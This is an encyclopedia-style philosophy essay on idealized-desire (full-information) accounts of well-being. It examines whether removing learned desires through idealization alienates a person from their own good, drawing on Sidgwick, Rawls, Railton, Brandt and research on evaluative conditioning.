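# Alienation objections to idealized-desire accounts of well-being when learned desires are removed

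## What is an idealized-desire account of well-being?

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it. Hedonists hold that it consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship, benefit people whether or not they want them, while desire theorists hold that a person's well-being depends on what that person wants. An idealized-desire account is a desire theory on which well-being depends on what people would want under improved conditions, usually with full information and no errors in reasoning, even where this differs from what they want now. Much of the argument about such accounts concerns how much a person under those conditions would still have in common with the actual person, especially if the improvement removes desires that the actual person learned.

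### Well-being, desire and subjectivism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes what is good from what is good for someone or something. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting. Similarly, giving money to a development charity may be morally good and may help the recipients, but whether it makes the giver's own life go better is an open question. A philosopher can therefore count something as part of a person's good without recommending it morally, and idealized-desire theorists readily do this.

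A person who wants a train ticket in order to see a friend has an instrumental desire for the ticket. If the person wants to see the friend for its own sake, that desire is intrinsic. Some intrinsic desires are learned, meaning that they come from experience, teaching or conditioning. People learn to want to play the cello well or to keep the Sabbath, for example, whereas nobody has to learn to want relief from pain. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) describes how choosing an occupation gives a person, over time, a definite pattern of wants, partly typical of the occupation and partly their own.

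Most idealized-desire accounts are forms of subjectivism, the view that things are good for a person because of that person's own desires or similar attitudes. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel (2009) distinguishes this view from the weaker claim that desires reliably track what is good for people, much as a thermometer tracks the temperature. A subjectivist thinks that a desire of the right sort makes its object good for the person.

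### Where actual desires go wrong

On the simplest desire theory, something is good for a person if and only if that person desires it. Yonatan Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives a quick counterexample in which someone wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. Two of Sobel's cases are more instructive because one shows that a person can desire something that isn't good for them, and the other shows that something can be good for a person who doesn't desire it.

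A woman might desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. The marriage would be unhappy and would fail, so desiring something is not enough to make it good for you. A present desire isn't necessary either, because someone with no desire to taste pineapple would still benefit from eating some if they would love it on trying it.

The woman lacks a fact that a sufficiently frank friend could tell her, whereas the pineapple-refuser lacks the experience of a taste, which is harder to convey in words. This is why full-information theorists usually require a person to grasp what each option would be like, as well as to have true beliefs. For Sobel, the best rationale for idealizing is that the desires that deserve authority are those a person forms with an accurate understanding of the option. Idealizing is meant to change some of what people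 want, and here information would presumably remove one of the woman's desires and give the pineapple-refuser a new one.

### Sidgwick's forecast and Rawls's plan of life

Sobel traces the inspiration for idealized-desire accounts to John Stuart Mill, who proposed to rank two options by the preference of a person fully acquainted with both. But the formula that later writers took up comes from *Methods of Ethics*, by the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick reached it by correcting Hobbes's cruder idea that a man calls good whatever he desires. He first limits the idea to what the man wants for himself and not as a means. Even then, a man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him. Sidgwick thinks the man foresees the bad effects without "fore-feeling" them, so the thought of them is too faint to change what he wants. The thing may also disappoint him when he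 gets it, whatever its after-effects. Sidgwick therefore considers what people actually desire to be, as such, only "apparent good".

Sidgwick instead appeals to the desirable, which is what a person would desire if they judged it attainable and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what it would be like to have it. He includes the attainability condition because prudent people train themselves not to want things they can't bring about, such as fine weather or perfect health, without thinking these things any less good.

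Judging a person's good on the whole, rather than the goodness of a single object, requires counting consequences. Sidgwick denies that a choice served someone's good just because they never came to regret it, since some kinds of conduct alter what people are inclined to want. A person may lose the taste for a greater good, stay satisfied with a lesser one and live until death "the life of a contented pig". Sidgwick therefore appeals to what the person would desire now, and gives no independent weight to desires that the choice itself would produce. On his account, a person's good on the whole is what that person would now desire and seek if they accurately foresaw where every available line of conduct leads and adequately imagined what each would involve.

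Sidgwick was less committed to this formula than its later use suggests. He calls it an "intelligible and admissible" reading of the word "good", and notes that it involves only actual or hypothetical facts, with no separate judgement of value. He then says that a stronger reading fits common sense better: a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. This reading brings back a normative notion that the first formula did not need.

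Rawls kept the first formula and applied it to plans of life. A person's good depends on their rational plan, which must meet two conditions. It must be consistent with the principles of rational choice, such as preferring a plan that achieves more of one's aims or achieves them more surely. Several plans usually meet this condition, so the rational plan must also be the one among them that the person would choose with "full deliberative rationality", that is, fully aware of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. The imagined chooser makes no mistakes of calculation and has no misconceptions about what he really wants. Real people can only do their best with what they know. If they do, and things turn out badly, Rawls does not fault them, but he still says that their apparent good differed from their real good.

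Rawls says that a desire may come from an accidental association or an overreaction to some earlier deprivation, and he thinks this especially likely with aversions formed in youth. Seeing where a desire came from can make it lose its appeal. He credits these remarks to Richard Brandt, whose own test was to represent the relevant facts to oneself vividly and repeatedly and see which desires survive. But Rawls adds that a desire with an unfortunate history may still fit into a rational plan, and even improve it, in which case it is perfectly rational.

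### Railton's A and A+

Someone who had everything the informed person seems to need would be quite remarkable. Shemmer lists the requirements: full information about all the lives open to the person, the capacity to understand it, experience of those lives, and instrumental rationality (choosing effective means to one's ends). In his example, an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics, discovered the joy of proving complicated theorems, and would like to tackle a hard mathematical problem. That desire seems to have very little to do with what would make a good life for the labourer.

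In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines giving an actual individual, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of the facts and laws of nature that bear on A's body, psychology, circumstances and history. The result is A+, A's idealized self, who also makes no errors in fitting means to ends.

Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. He does not ask what A+ wants for himself, because the idealization may well have changed A+'s own interests. For instance, A+ doesn't want more information because he already has all of it, but A could still gain from learning more. Philosophers call Railton's approach the advice model, as opposed to an example model, on which A's good would follow from what A+ wants to do in A+'s own situation. Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically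 unable to set aside his present desires when he imagines being A, and compares this to the way measuring something can disturb it.

Railton illustrates the account with Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his idealized counterpart, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated as well as homesick, which Lonnie cannot tell by introspection. Milk is hard to digest and would further upset his stomach and worsen the dehydration, whereas plenty of clear fluids would soon improve his condition and help with the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find the fluids. Given this knowledge, Lonnie-Plus might want himself, if he were in Lonnie's place, to want clear fluids instead of milk, or at least to act as someone with that want would act. Clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, even though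 he doesn't want them. Railton roughly summarizes a person's good as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

According to Railton, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of the facts that Lonnie-Plus relies on, including the dehydration, the effects of the various drinks, and Lonnie's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. He calls these facts the reduction basis. He compares the case to radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist may assign a probability of one fifth to some rate of decay, but that judgement does not explain why the probability is one fifth. Similarly, Lonnie's interests explain Lonnie-Plus's verdict rather than resulting from it.

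This fits awkwardly with the strict definition of subjectivism, on which desires ground well-being, even though Sobel counts Railton among the philosophers who developed full-information accounts. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because much of the reduction basis consists of what Lonnie is like, including what he is disposed to enjoy and want. Railton suggests in a footnote that a general theory of how beliefs and desires vary together would let us drop the imaginary A+.

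All three formulas leave the content of a person's good open, which some critics consider a defect. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, Welfare, Utility and Quality of Life* uses Rawls's example of a man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. He accepts that nobody is interested and that the results are useless, and he makes no logical error. He keeps his aim despite knowing the facts, yet that hardly seems enough to make him better off for fulfilling it. Railton accepts results of this kind. He thinks some people may be such that unappetizing things are essential to their flourishing, and that it is better to call such ends immoral or philistine than to insist that they could never be part of anyone's good.

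### What Lonnie's case leaves out

Lonnie can also learn to drink clear fluids without help from Lonnie-Plus. As Railton continues the story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, then happens to see a 7-Up sign, buys several bottles, and feels much better by the next morning. The next time he falls ill abroad he looks for 7-Up, or failing that a local lime soda or the mineral water he used to scorn. Over the years he develops a real desire for clear drinks in such circumstances and an aversion to milk, through trial and error and some pleasant associations rather than ideal reasoning. Whether the new desire is learned in the strict sense depends on whether he wants the drinks for themselves or for the relief, which Railton leaves open. Either way, he has come through experience to want what is good for him. Railton thinks that culture does this too, and that it can equally well instil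 wants at odds with a person's interests. So there is no general reason to treat a learned desire as a mistake that information should remove.

Lonnie's case is also easy because information would change his choice of drink but not what he wants for its own sake. As Xuanpu Zhuang (2025) observes in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, clear fluids are good for Lonnie only as a means. Health is intrinsically good for him, and he presumably wanted it all along. Cases are harder when information would change someone's intrinsic desires. Zhuang imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country while a music festival goes on near his apartment. Full information might turn David into a music fan, and the informed David might then want the actual David to go to the festival. But if the actual David has no feeling for music, Zhuang doubts that going would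 do him any good. Railton can reply that A+ knows exactly how little David would enjoy the festival and can advise him accordingly. This reply assumes that A+ still gives weight to what David enjoys and cares about.

An idealized-desire account holds that what is good for a person, A, depends on what a fully informed version of A, called A+, would want for A. The alienation objection is that A+ may be too unlike A to settle what is good for A. If full information would remove desires that A learned and has built a life around, A+'s wishes for A may count for little more than a well-informed stranger's opinions.

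## How would full information remove learned desires?

Information can easily change someone's choice of means, as it would with Lonnie's milk. It is less clear how a fact could remove an intrinsic desire, because such desires don't rest on expectations about consequences. The philosopher Richard Brandt gave a detailed answer in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He argued that people acquire intrinsic desires through conditioning and can lose them through similar processes, and that thinking vividly about the facts can start those processes.

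### How people come to want things and stop wanting them

Brandt uses "valence" for both desires and aversions. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt counts a valence as intrinsic if it would persist when the person put all thought of its object's probable consequences out of mind. By this test, a cellist's desire to play well is intrinsic if she would still have it without thinking of applause or income.

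Adrian Piper sets out the learning theory behind Brandt's argument in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* of her book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. In classical conditioning, a person repeatedly has a neutral experience together with something innately pleasant or unpleasant, and comes to respond to the neutral experience in the same way. In direct conditioning, the thought of something pleasant repeatedly occurs together with something unpleasant, until the person recoils from the thought. In stimulus generalization, a person who has learned to like one thing also likes similar things, and the more similar they are, the stronger the liking.

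People unlearn desires in three ways:

- **Counterconditioning** replaces the pleasant companion with an unpleasant one, so that the person learns the opposite response.
- **Inhibition** removes the companion. The person keeps meeting the once-neutral thing on its own until it no longer attracts them. Psychologists usually call this extinction.
- **Discrimination** works against generalization. The person reminds themselves how the thing they originally liked or disliked differs from things that merely resemble it.

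Piper considers discrimination the most important of the three for Brandt's argument. It also most resembles ordinary reflection, since a person can do it just by thinking, whereas the other two seem to require that something happen to the person. Brandt, however, thinks all three can happen in thought, through what he calls verbal self-stimulation.

### Cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt uses the name "cognitive psychotherapy" for his test, in which a person must represent the facts vividly, repeatedly and "at an appropriate time". Sennett points out that the name is misleading, because Brandt doesn't mean the school of therapy with a similar name and his procedure needs no therapist.

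Brandt limits the information in two ways, which Velleman (1988) describes before criticizing the procedure. It must be available, meaning roughly that the science of the person's day accepts it or publicly accessible evidence supports it. It must also be relevant, meaning that it would affect what the person wants if they had it clearly in mind. Brandt's reflective person therefore knows much less than Railton's A+. A desire that would have survived cognitive psychotherapy in 1900 could fail to survive it today because of later scientific discoveries.

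Brandt also requires the person to rely on reflection alone, without the influence of someone's prestige, evaluative language, external rewards and punishments, or artificially induced states such as relaxation. Sennett explains that Brandt thinks any of these could bring in somebody's values along with the facts. Brandt wants ethics to be justified by facts and logic only, and he also holds that a moral code must appeal to desires that people actually or rationally have.

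Suppose a woman dislikes dogs because one bit her when she was six. She recalls what happened and how that dog differed from the dogs she meets now. She considers how rarely dogs bite, and pictures her neighbours' placid dogs in detail. She does this many times, including when she notices the aversion coming on. Nobody ridicules her for the aversion or rewards her for petting a dog. Brandt counts the aversion as irrational if it dwindles, and as rational if it would persist however often she did this.

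By calling a desire "rational", Brandt therefore means only that having it is not irrational. He doesn't suggest that anyone without it is making a mistake. Cognitive psychotherapy can also create desires, as it might for someone who discovers what pineapple tastes like, and Brandt counts these as rational too. As Piper quotes him, a rational desire "can confront, or will even be produced by, awareness of the truth". Loeb (1995) summarizes the process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic".

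The result matters for well-being because Brandt proposes to replace the word "good" with "rationally desired". He presents this as a reform of the language and claims it would lose nothing identifiable that philosophers want to say with "good". So if cognitive psychotherapy would remove a woman's intrinsic desire to keep the Sabbath, that desire does not make keeping it good for her.

### Four kinds of mistaken desire

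Brandt criticizes a learned desire only if clear awareness of the facts would remove it because of how the person acquired it. Criticizing every learned desire would rule out almost everything people care about, since conditioning produces a cellist's love of the cello as well as a fear of dogs. Brandt describes four common kinds of desire that fail his test. The examples below are Piper's.

The first kind depends on a false belief. Someone wants to be a stockbroker because he thinks his parents wish him to be financially secure for life. He then discovers that they care more about his happiness, and don't think he needs such security to be happy. As described, this desire looks instrumental, because he wants the job as a means of satisfying his parents. The example tests Brandt's theory only if the man has since come to want the career for its own sake, so that the false belief explains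 how the desire began but no longer sustains it. It is then much less obvious that correcting the belief would remove the desire.

Another kind of learned desire comes from a person's culture, including its advertising, rather than from experience of the thing itself. People may look down on a low-prestige occupation they would find quite satisfying if they tried it. Much like Sobel's pineapple-refuser, they lack the relevant experience, and vivid information about the work might supply some of it.

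A third kind comes from generalizing from untypical cases, as with the woman who dislikes all dogs. Piper also mentions adults who are averse to play because, as children, they associated it with their parents' disapproval. They assume that a connection specific to their childhood holds generally, and so avoid relaxation and humour altogether.

Finally, Rawls mentions desires that are an overreaction to early deprivation. Childhood poverty may produce a drive to accumulate wealth, and childhood neglect a drive for recognition. Piper doubts that reflecting on the origin of such a desire would remove it. A rich man who thinks about his early poverty may congratulate himself on how far he has come and want his wealthy life even more. The desire may also be so deep in his character that nothing would remove it.

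Brandt noticed that discrimination could weaken far more desires than these four kinds. Every learned desire began with particular experiences, and a person can always remind themselves how its present object differs from the original one. In a passage that Piper quotes, Brandt asks how many responses would be irrational if it were enough that such reminders could conceivably weaken them. His list includes a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother, and even the desire for one's own happiness. Brandt rejects this standard, which would make virtually all learned likes and desires irrational. He holds that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it".

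Piper replies that the word "actually" adds nothing here, because Brandt is still talking about what would happen, which is a matter of what is conceivable, and we can conceive of either sort of desire disappearing. This objection seems mistaken. We can conceive of a steel bar snapping in someone's hands, but facts about steel explain why it wouldn't snap if they tried to bend it. Similarly, facts about a particular woman may make it true that her affection for her mother would survive any amount of reflection on how she acquired it. Piper has a better point about evidence. We often can't tell whether a desire would survive the procedure without trying it, yet Brandt makes general claims about which desires are rational, such as benevolent ones, without waiting for the results.

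### Does the result depend on how the person pictures the facts?

Velleman objects that the same facts can affect a person's desires differently depending on whether the person represents them in words, figures, pictures or imagined scenes. Nobody can think of a fact without representing it in some way, so there may be no single set of desires that a person would have after exposure to the facts.

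Suppose that a man loves mountaineering for its own sake. He could learn its dangers accurately from a table of death rates, from photographs of an accident, or from a long conversation with a climber's widow. After studying the table for a month, he may want to climb as much as before, but after a month with the photographs he may not want to climb at all. Requiring an "ideally vivid" representation doesn't determine which result counts, because photographs of the summit at dawn are vivid too. Brandt could choose the representation that leads to the more sensible desire, but he would then rely on a value judgement, which his procedure was meant to replace.

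Brandt's best reply draws on what he says about choosing between actions. He admits that people can't get every feature of their options adequately before the mind at once. As Piper quotes him, they should try to get the outcomes "as vividly (and equally) before the mind as possible", and accept that they will fall short of ideal rationality. The demand for equality rules out one-sided exposure, so the mountaineer can't look at photographs of the accident and read only a dry description of the summit. Brandt could add that some facts have a natural standard of representation. Imagining the taste of pineapple well means imagining something close to how it would taste, and a person who imagines it as sour is wrong however vivid the image is.

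This reply deals with biased selections of facts and with facts about what experiences are like. It doesn't help if two balanced representations lead to different desires, as might happen if the mountaineer saw all the facts as figures or all of them as photographs. A risk of one in a thousand has no particular feel that a correct image could match. Brandt might then say that a desire is irrational if it would fade under every accurate and balanced representation, and rational if it would survive them all. But some desires would survive under one and fade under another, and he could not classify these as either rational or irrational.

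Brandt leaves no room for desires that the facts don't settle, because he counts every desire that isn't irrational as rational. Sennett criticizes this on separate grounds. He suggests that a desire might be irrational if Brandt's procedure would alter it, rational if the procedure would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if the procedure would have no effect. A third category would suit Velleman's cases too. It would probably contain many learned desires, since a person's attachment to a career or a religion is tied to particular images and stories about it.

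### Is survival only a psychological accident?

Piper compares Brandt's procedure with Mill's ranking of pleasures by informed preference. On what she calls the democratic reading of Mill, a pleasure is higher because the informed majority prefers it. On the elite reading, the majority's experience enables them to recognize which pleasure was already higher. She thinks Mill held the elite view, whereas Brandt takes the democratic view of desires. On this view, a desire that survives cognitive psychotherapy is rational whatever its object and whatever the reason it survives, so its resistance to change counts in its favour.

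Piper's example is a desire for alcoholic oblivion. A drinker has read in *The New England Journal of Medicine* how alcohol damages the liver and shortens life, and wants to drink just as much as before. Since information is relevant only if it affects the desire, Piper concludes that the medical facts are irrelevant to whether his desire is rational. Brandt accepts such results. Sennett quotes him as saying that some desires may resist extinction because people learned them so firmly at an early age, and that these count as rational by Brandt's definition. Sennett adds the examples of a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger to himself, and an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends and still can't control his drinking. He thinks a theory that counts their desires as rational has missed the clearest cases of irrationality.

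Brandt has a good answer to the example as Piper gives it. Cognitive psychotherapy requires more than reading an article once. The drinker has to repeatedly picture his own illness and the effect on his children, including when he wants a drink. If this would weaken the desire, the medical facts were relevant even though reading about them had no effect, because relevance depends on what the information would do under these conditions. We can then criticize the drinker for not taking the information seriously. But if the craving would persist through this, Piper's objection stands.

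Brandt can still reply that if the drinker's desire survives full information, this shows only that the desire, however destructive, doesn't depend on ignorance, not that it is sensible. Further facts are therefore no argument against it. The drinker may also have rational desires to live and to keep his family, and these count against drinking. To say more than this, Brandt would need the elite reading, on which a person keeps a desire because they recognize something rational in its content. Piper acknowledges that Brandt would then have to explain this capacity and what people recognize with it, and would be supporting a Kantian view. Someone who wants a person's good to depend on that person's own desires has a reason to avoid the elite reading.

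But the reply doesn't explain why the desires that survive should have authority over a person's good. Sennett points out that drugs, behaviour modification and psychoanalysis alter desires just as facts do, and nobody thinks a desire is mistaken because a drug would remove it. We treat evidence as the proper influence on beliefs because beliefs can be true or false. Brandt would need a comparable reason for treating facts as the proper influence on intrinsic desires, and it isn't enough that facts change some of them. The reason seems fairly clear for the woman who dislikes dogs, since her aversion presumably includes an expectation of being hurt. It is harder to find one for a person who simply loves Christmas carols.

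### Do conditioned likes fade?

Brandt knew that his argument depended on the psychology of his day. According to Sennett, he promised to state the generalizations he relied on, and said that even if they needed revising, his book would show others how to use later theories in the same way.

Part of Brandt's evidence came from therapies in which patients confronted facts about their desires and then changed their behaviour. Sennett objects that many of these therapies combined the facts with relaxation or hypnosis, apparently because relaxed people take in the information more readily. If so, the results don't show what the facts would do alone, and Brandt's procedure excludes relaxation. Brandt does include repetition and vividness, but Sennett thinks these are no more cognitive than some of the things Brandt leaves out, since a person doesn't normally need to hear a fact forty times to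 appreciate it.

Laboratory research on evaluative conditioning offers a more direct test. Experimenters repeatedly show people a neutral stimulus, such as an unfamiliar picture, together with something they already like or dislike. People's ratings of the neutral stimulus usually shift toward their ratings of the thing it was paired with. To test extinction, the experimenters then present the stimulus alone several times and see whether the new like or dislike fades. This procedure closely resembles Brandt's inhibition.

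Baeyens, Crombez and colleagues (1988), in *Once in Contact Always in Contact*, tested the idea that people learn in two ways. In signal learning, a person learns that one thing predicts another, as a tone might predict a shock. In evaluative learning, a person comes to like or dislike a thing because it was paired with something they already liked or disliked. Earlier researchers had proposed that extinction, in which the thing is later presented alone, weakens signal learning but not evaluative learning. Baeyens and colleagues concluded that evaluative learning does resist extinction. Davey also describes it as strongly resistant, since presenting the stimulus alone doesn't change how much people like it.

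*Extinction of Likes and dislikes* describes a 2000 study in which De Houwer, Baeyens and two colleagues assigned people to a standard group or an extinction group. Both groups saw eight pairs of stimuli seven times each. The extinction group then saw the formerly neutral stimuli five times without their companions. The two groups showed no significant difference in how much the pairings had altered their likes and dislikes. However, five exposures are few, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that extinction had no effect. The paper also reports work with electric shocks in which the effect of the pairings returned to neutral during extinction.

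The broadest quantitative summary is a 2010 meta-analysis by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues, which pooled 214 studies. The average effect of pairing on liking was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52), a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. Effects were larger immediately after the pairings than after extinction. So the early claim that exposure does not change acquired likes was probably too strong, although it is still reasonable to think that they fade less readily than expectations do.

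These likes were also only minutes old, and they were for things the participants had no reason to care about. A cellist's love of the cello has years of pleasure, friendship and effort behind it. If five exposures barely affect a liking acquired in a single session, it would be surprising if repeated thoughts about the origin of the cellist's love removed it. The comparison isn't exact, because the experimenters presented a stimulus, whereas Brandt's person thinks about facts. Extinction experiments don't tell us how well discrimination would work on a desire like the cellist's.

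Davey notes that in evaluative conditioning, people sometimes seem to acquire likes without being able to say, during the experiment or afterwards, which things had been paired. This would also cause trouble for Brandt, because someone in this position couldn't easily reflect on where a desire came from, though a fully informed A+ would know. Hofmann and colleagues found stronger effects in people who were aware of the pairings, so the difficulty may affect only a minority of learned likes.

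Counterconditioning looks more promising than extinction. In experiments comparing the two, pairing a liked thing with something unpleasant reduced the liking more than presenting it alone. Brandt doesn't allow anyone to punish the person, but vivid thought can supply the unpleasantness. A smoker who pictures a diseased lung whenever he thinks of a cigarette is counterconditioning himself with an accurate image. Cognitive psychotherapy, when it works, may well work this way. This explanation also makes Velleman's objection more pressing, because an accurate image may change the desire by being horrible, and a dull statement of the same fact would then leave the desire unchanged.

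### Does extinction erase what a person learned?

Even when a conditioned response disappears, the learning behind it often remains. Psychologists have found that an extinguished response may come back after time has passed, when the person or animal returns to the original surroundings, or after encountering the unpleasant or pleasant thing that first produced it again. A reminder of the extinction sessions makes the response less likely to return. Many psychologists therefore think that extinction teaches something new that competes with the old learning instead of erasing it. Much of this evidence comes from animals and from responses such as fear, so it may apply less well to likes.

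This raises a question about time for Brandt, who asks whether a desire would survive cognitive psychotherapy but does not say how long it must stay away. Suppose the woman loses her aversion to dogs after weeks of reflection, but it returns a year later when she hears a growl in the street where the dog bit her. Because cognitive psychotherapy removed the aversion for a while, it may count as irrational by Brandt's definition, even though she will have to live with it. On an account such as Railton's, A+ would always have all the facts vividly in mind, and so would resemble someone who never leaves the extinction session. A+ might then lack a desire only because it is dormant in him, while A will go on having it in ordinary surroundings.

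### Which desires would go?

Aversions that contain a prediction seem most likely to disappear. Someone who fears dogs expects a bite, and someone who despises a low-prestige job probably expects to be bored or humiliated by it. Better information corrects the expectation, and extinction affects signal learning more clearly than other kinds of learning. Few people would feel alienated from an idealized self who had lost these aversions.

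Plain likes and dislikes are harder to remove. They include much that people would be sorry to lose, such as a taste for the food of their childhood or affection for a particular place. They also include some desires that Brandt hoped to remove, since a rich man's love of money may no longer involve any belief about poverty that he could correct. Norman Daniels, whom Sennett quotes, considers cognitive psychotherapy too weak for this reason, and thinks an intermediate approach would use more powerful techniques on clearly mistaken desires. But someone would then have to decide which desires are clearly mistaken, which Brandt's procedure was supposed to determine.

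Much of what people care about most rests on both liking and belief. A woman may keep the Sabbath because she believes that God commands it, because her parents kept it, and because she loves the quiet. If she lost the belief, she might still love the quiet, or she might find that her love of it had depended on the belief. Brandt's theory implies that there is a fact about which would happen, but the experiments are little help in predicting it. So critics can't assume that a fully informed person would lose most learned desires, and on the present evidence Brandt's procedure would probably leave most of them in place. The alienation objection has more force against theorists who, like Railton, give A+ unlimited powers of thought and imagination, because no experiment on ordinary people can show which desires would survive in someone like that.

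## Why should a person's good not be alien to them?

Railton, who introduced A+ in 1986, also wrote the passage that philosophers usually quote when they complain that a theory makes a person's good alien to them. It comes from "Facts and Values", published the same year, and Andrew Alwood (2023) quotes it at length in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*. Railton asks whether every normative judgement must find an "internal resonance" in the people it applies to. He isn't convinced that this holds for norms in general, but he accepts that what is intrinsically valuable for a person must be connected with something that would appeal to them "in some degree", "at least if he were rational and aware". Without this connection, he thinks, we would have an "intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers call this requirement the alienation constraint,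 or sometimes the resonance constraint.

In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, James Fanciullo uses the case of Ann to motivate the claim that a person's good should not be alien to them. Ann finds her job only tedious and meaningless, her family is manipulative and toxic, and her religion only shames and demeans her. Work, family and religion may be good for most people, but it would be perverse to insist that they are intrinsically good for Ann.

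Alienation here means estrangement. Railton (1984) says in an earlier paper on morality, *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, that he can describe alienation in general only very roughly. Willem van der Deijl (2022), in *Can desire-satisfaction alienate our good?*, takes the relevant kind to be a gap between what someone judges and what they feel. If I judge that playing the piano is good for me but can't make myself feel any attraction to it, the piano remains alien to me.

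Railton's constraint is modest. It covers only intrinsic value, so it doesn't matter if clear fluids don't attract Lonnie, since they are good for him only as a means to health. It requires attraction only "in some degree". The words "at least if he were rational and aware" also allow a theorist to count an attraction that the person doesn't yet feel, and most of the difficulty comes from that clause.

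With the clause in place, Railton's own theory easily meets his constraint. Whatever is intrinsically good for A is something that A+ would want A to want for its own sake, so it is connected with what A would find attractive if he were rational and aware. But this shows only that A's good engages A+. To connect it with A as he is now, Railton claims that the views we would have without our present defects "would induce an internal resonance in us as we now are". This psychological claim is sometimes true. A man who learns that a wiser version of himself would want him to leave his job may then find the job harder to bear. But if information does little to remove plain likes and dislikes, it would be surprising if telling people what their informed selves like could easily instil them.

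### Brandt's requirement for moral codes

Brandt accepted a related requirement, that a moral code must appeal to people's actual or rational desires. Sennett reports that Norman Daniels calls this the disalienation constraint. It applies to moral codes, and Railton does not extend his own constraint to them. The disalienation constraint also doesn't require that people benefit from following the code. A code may ask a woman to do something that doesn't benefit her, as long as it appeals to something she wants, such as the relief of other people's suffering.

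Allowing rational desires as well as actual ones causes the same problem as Railton's clause. Suppose cognitive psychotherapy would make a miser generous. A code that requires him to give away half his income would then satisfy the constraint by appealing to his rational desires, although nothing in him as he is responds to it.

Daniels's main criticism is that Brandt can't consistently hold both constraints, and that they conflict with any attempt to base ethics on facts and logic alone. The miser shows one way this could happen. If the code must appeal to his actual desires, it may have to appeal to some that rest on mistakes, and then its justification rests on more than facts and logic. If it appeals to his rational desires, he can ask why desires he doesn't have should matter to him. Brandt can reply that the miser would have them if he faced the facts. But the claim that those desires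 deserve more weight than his actual ones is not itself a fact that cognitive psychotherapy could show him. Brandt could perhaps keep both constraints by claiming only that a clear-sighted person would not find the code alien, but he would then have to admit that many actual people might.

Loeb thinks full-information theories have survived clever counterexamples because they seem to accommodate two strong intuitions, roughly that a person's good must be able to motivate them and that people can be badly placed to know what their good is. He argues that no single theory can do justice to both. Brandt's reflective person, for example, uses only the information available in their own time and so remains fairly close to the actual person, but if the science of the day is wrong, the verdict may be wrong too. Railton's A+ has no such limit, but the more A+ differs from A, the less we can infer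 about what motivates A from what motivates A+.

Whether hypothetical motivation prevents alienation seems to depend on how easily the person could acquire it. A woman who refuses pineapple but would want it after one bite can easily acquire the attraction, so telling her that pineapple is good for her doesn't treat her good as something alien. But if someone would feel an attraction only after acquiring unlimited powers of imagination, they will never feel it, and calling it theirs does little to connect them with its object.

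### A good that leaves the person cold

Suppose Ruth has kept the Sabbath since childhood and wants to keep it for its own sake. Ruth-Plus, her idealized self, lost this desire when she became fully informed, and now thinks that few things compare with playing chess really well. She wants Ruth to want to become a strong player and to spend her Saturdays at tournaments. Ruth-Plus foresees that Ruth would succeed and feel nothing about it, but wants it for her anyway.

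Railton might reply that a real Ruth-Plus would care how Ruth felt. She may well, but full information and good means-end reasoning don't guarantee it. If she doesn't, Railton's account implies that being a strong chess player is intrinsically good for Ruth.

Ruth could object that the want is foreign to her because it has no basis in anything she cares about, or that she would get nothing from its satisfaction. She could also ask why Ruth-Plus has the authority to settle what is good for her. Connie Rosati (1995) presses this question of authority in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. In Murphy's (1999) summary, she argues that acquiring the necessary information would change a person so much that the resulting desires would not be normative for the actual person.

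Critics often treat these complaints as a single objection, alienation, but each can be true without the others. Pineapple is foreign to the present desires of the woman who refuses it, but she would get a lot from eating it. The woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart has a desire that is thoroughly her own, but satisfying it would make her miserable. Even if Ruth-Plus recommended exactly what Ruth already wants and enjoys, Ruth could still doubt that Ruth-Plus's wanting it is what makes it good for her.

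### Which versions of the constraint rule out the chess?

Several philosophers have tried to state the constraint more exactly. Fanciullo starts from Dale Dorsey's version, which requires that the person value the thing, and replaces it with one about feeling. Alwood finds four ideas in the literature, which he calls fit, alienation, affect and authority. The table shows how each version applies to Ruth.

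| Version | A thing is intrinsically good for a person only if | Could being a strong player be good for Ruth? |
|---|---|---|
| Railton's | it connects with what they would find attractive if rational and aware | Yes, because Ruth-Plus is attracted to it |
| Resonance (Dorsey) | they take a valuing attitude of the right sort toward it | No, if Ruth herself has to value it |
| Fit | it fits them | Unclear |
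| Alienation | they are not alienated from it | No |
| Affect | it does not leave them affectively cold | No, on the reading Alwood prefers |
| Authority | it is good by their own authority | Only if Ruth-Plus speaks for Ruth |
| Engagement (Fanciullo) | having it involves positive feeling in connection with it | No |

Dorsey's version comes closest to the complaint that the desire is foreign to Ruth. According to van der Deijl, Dorsey requires an actual attitude, which Ruth lacks. Fanciullo points out that the formula could also cover hypothetical attitudes, and a defender of Railton could then cite Ruth-Plus's admiration for chess.

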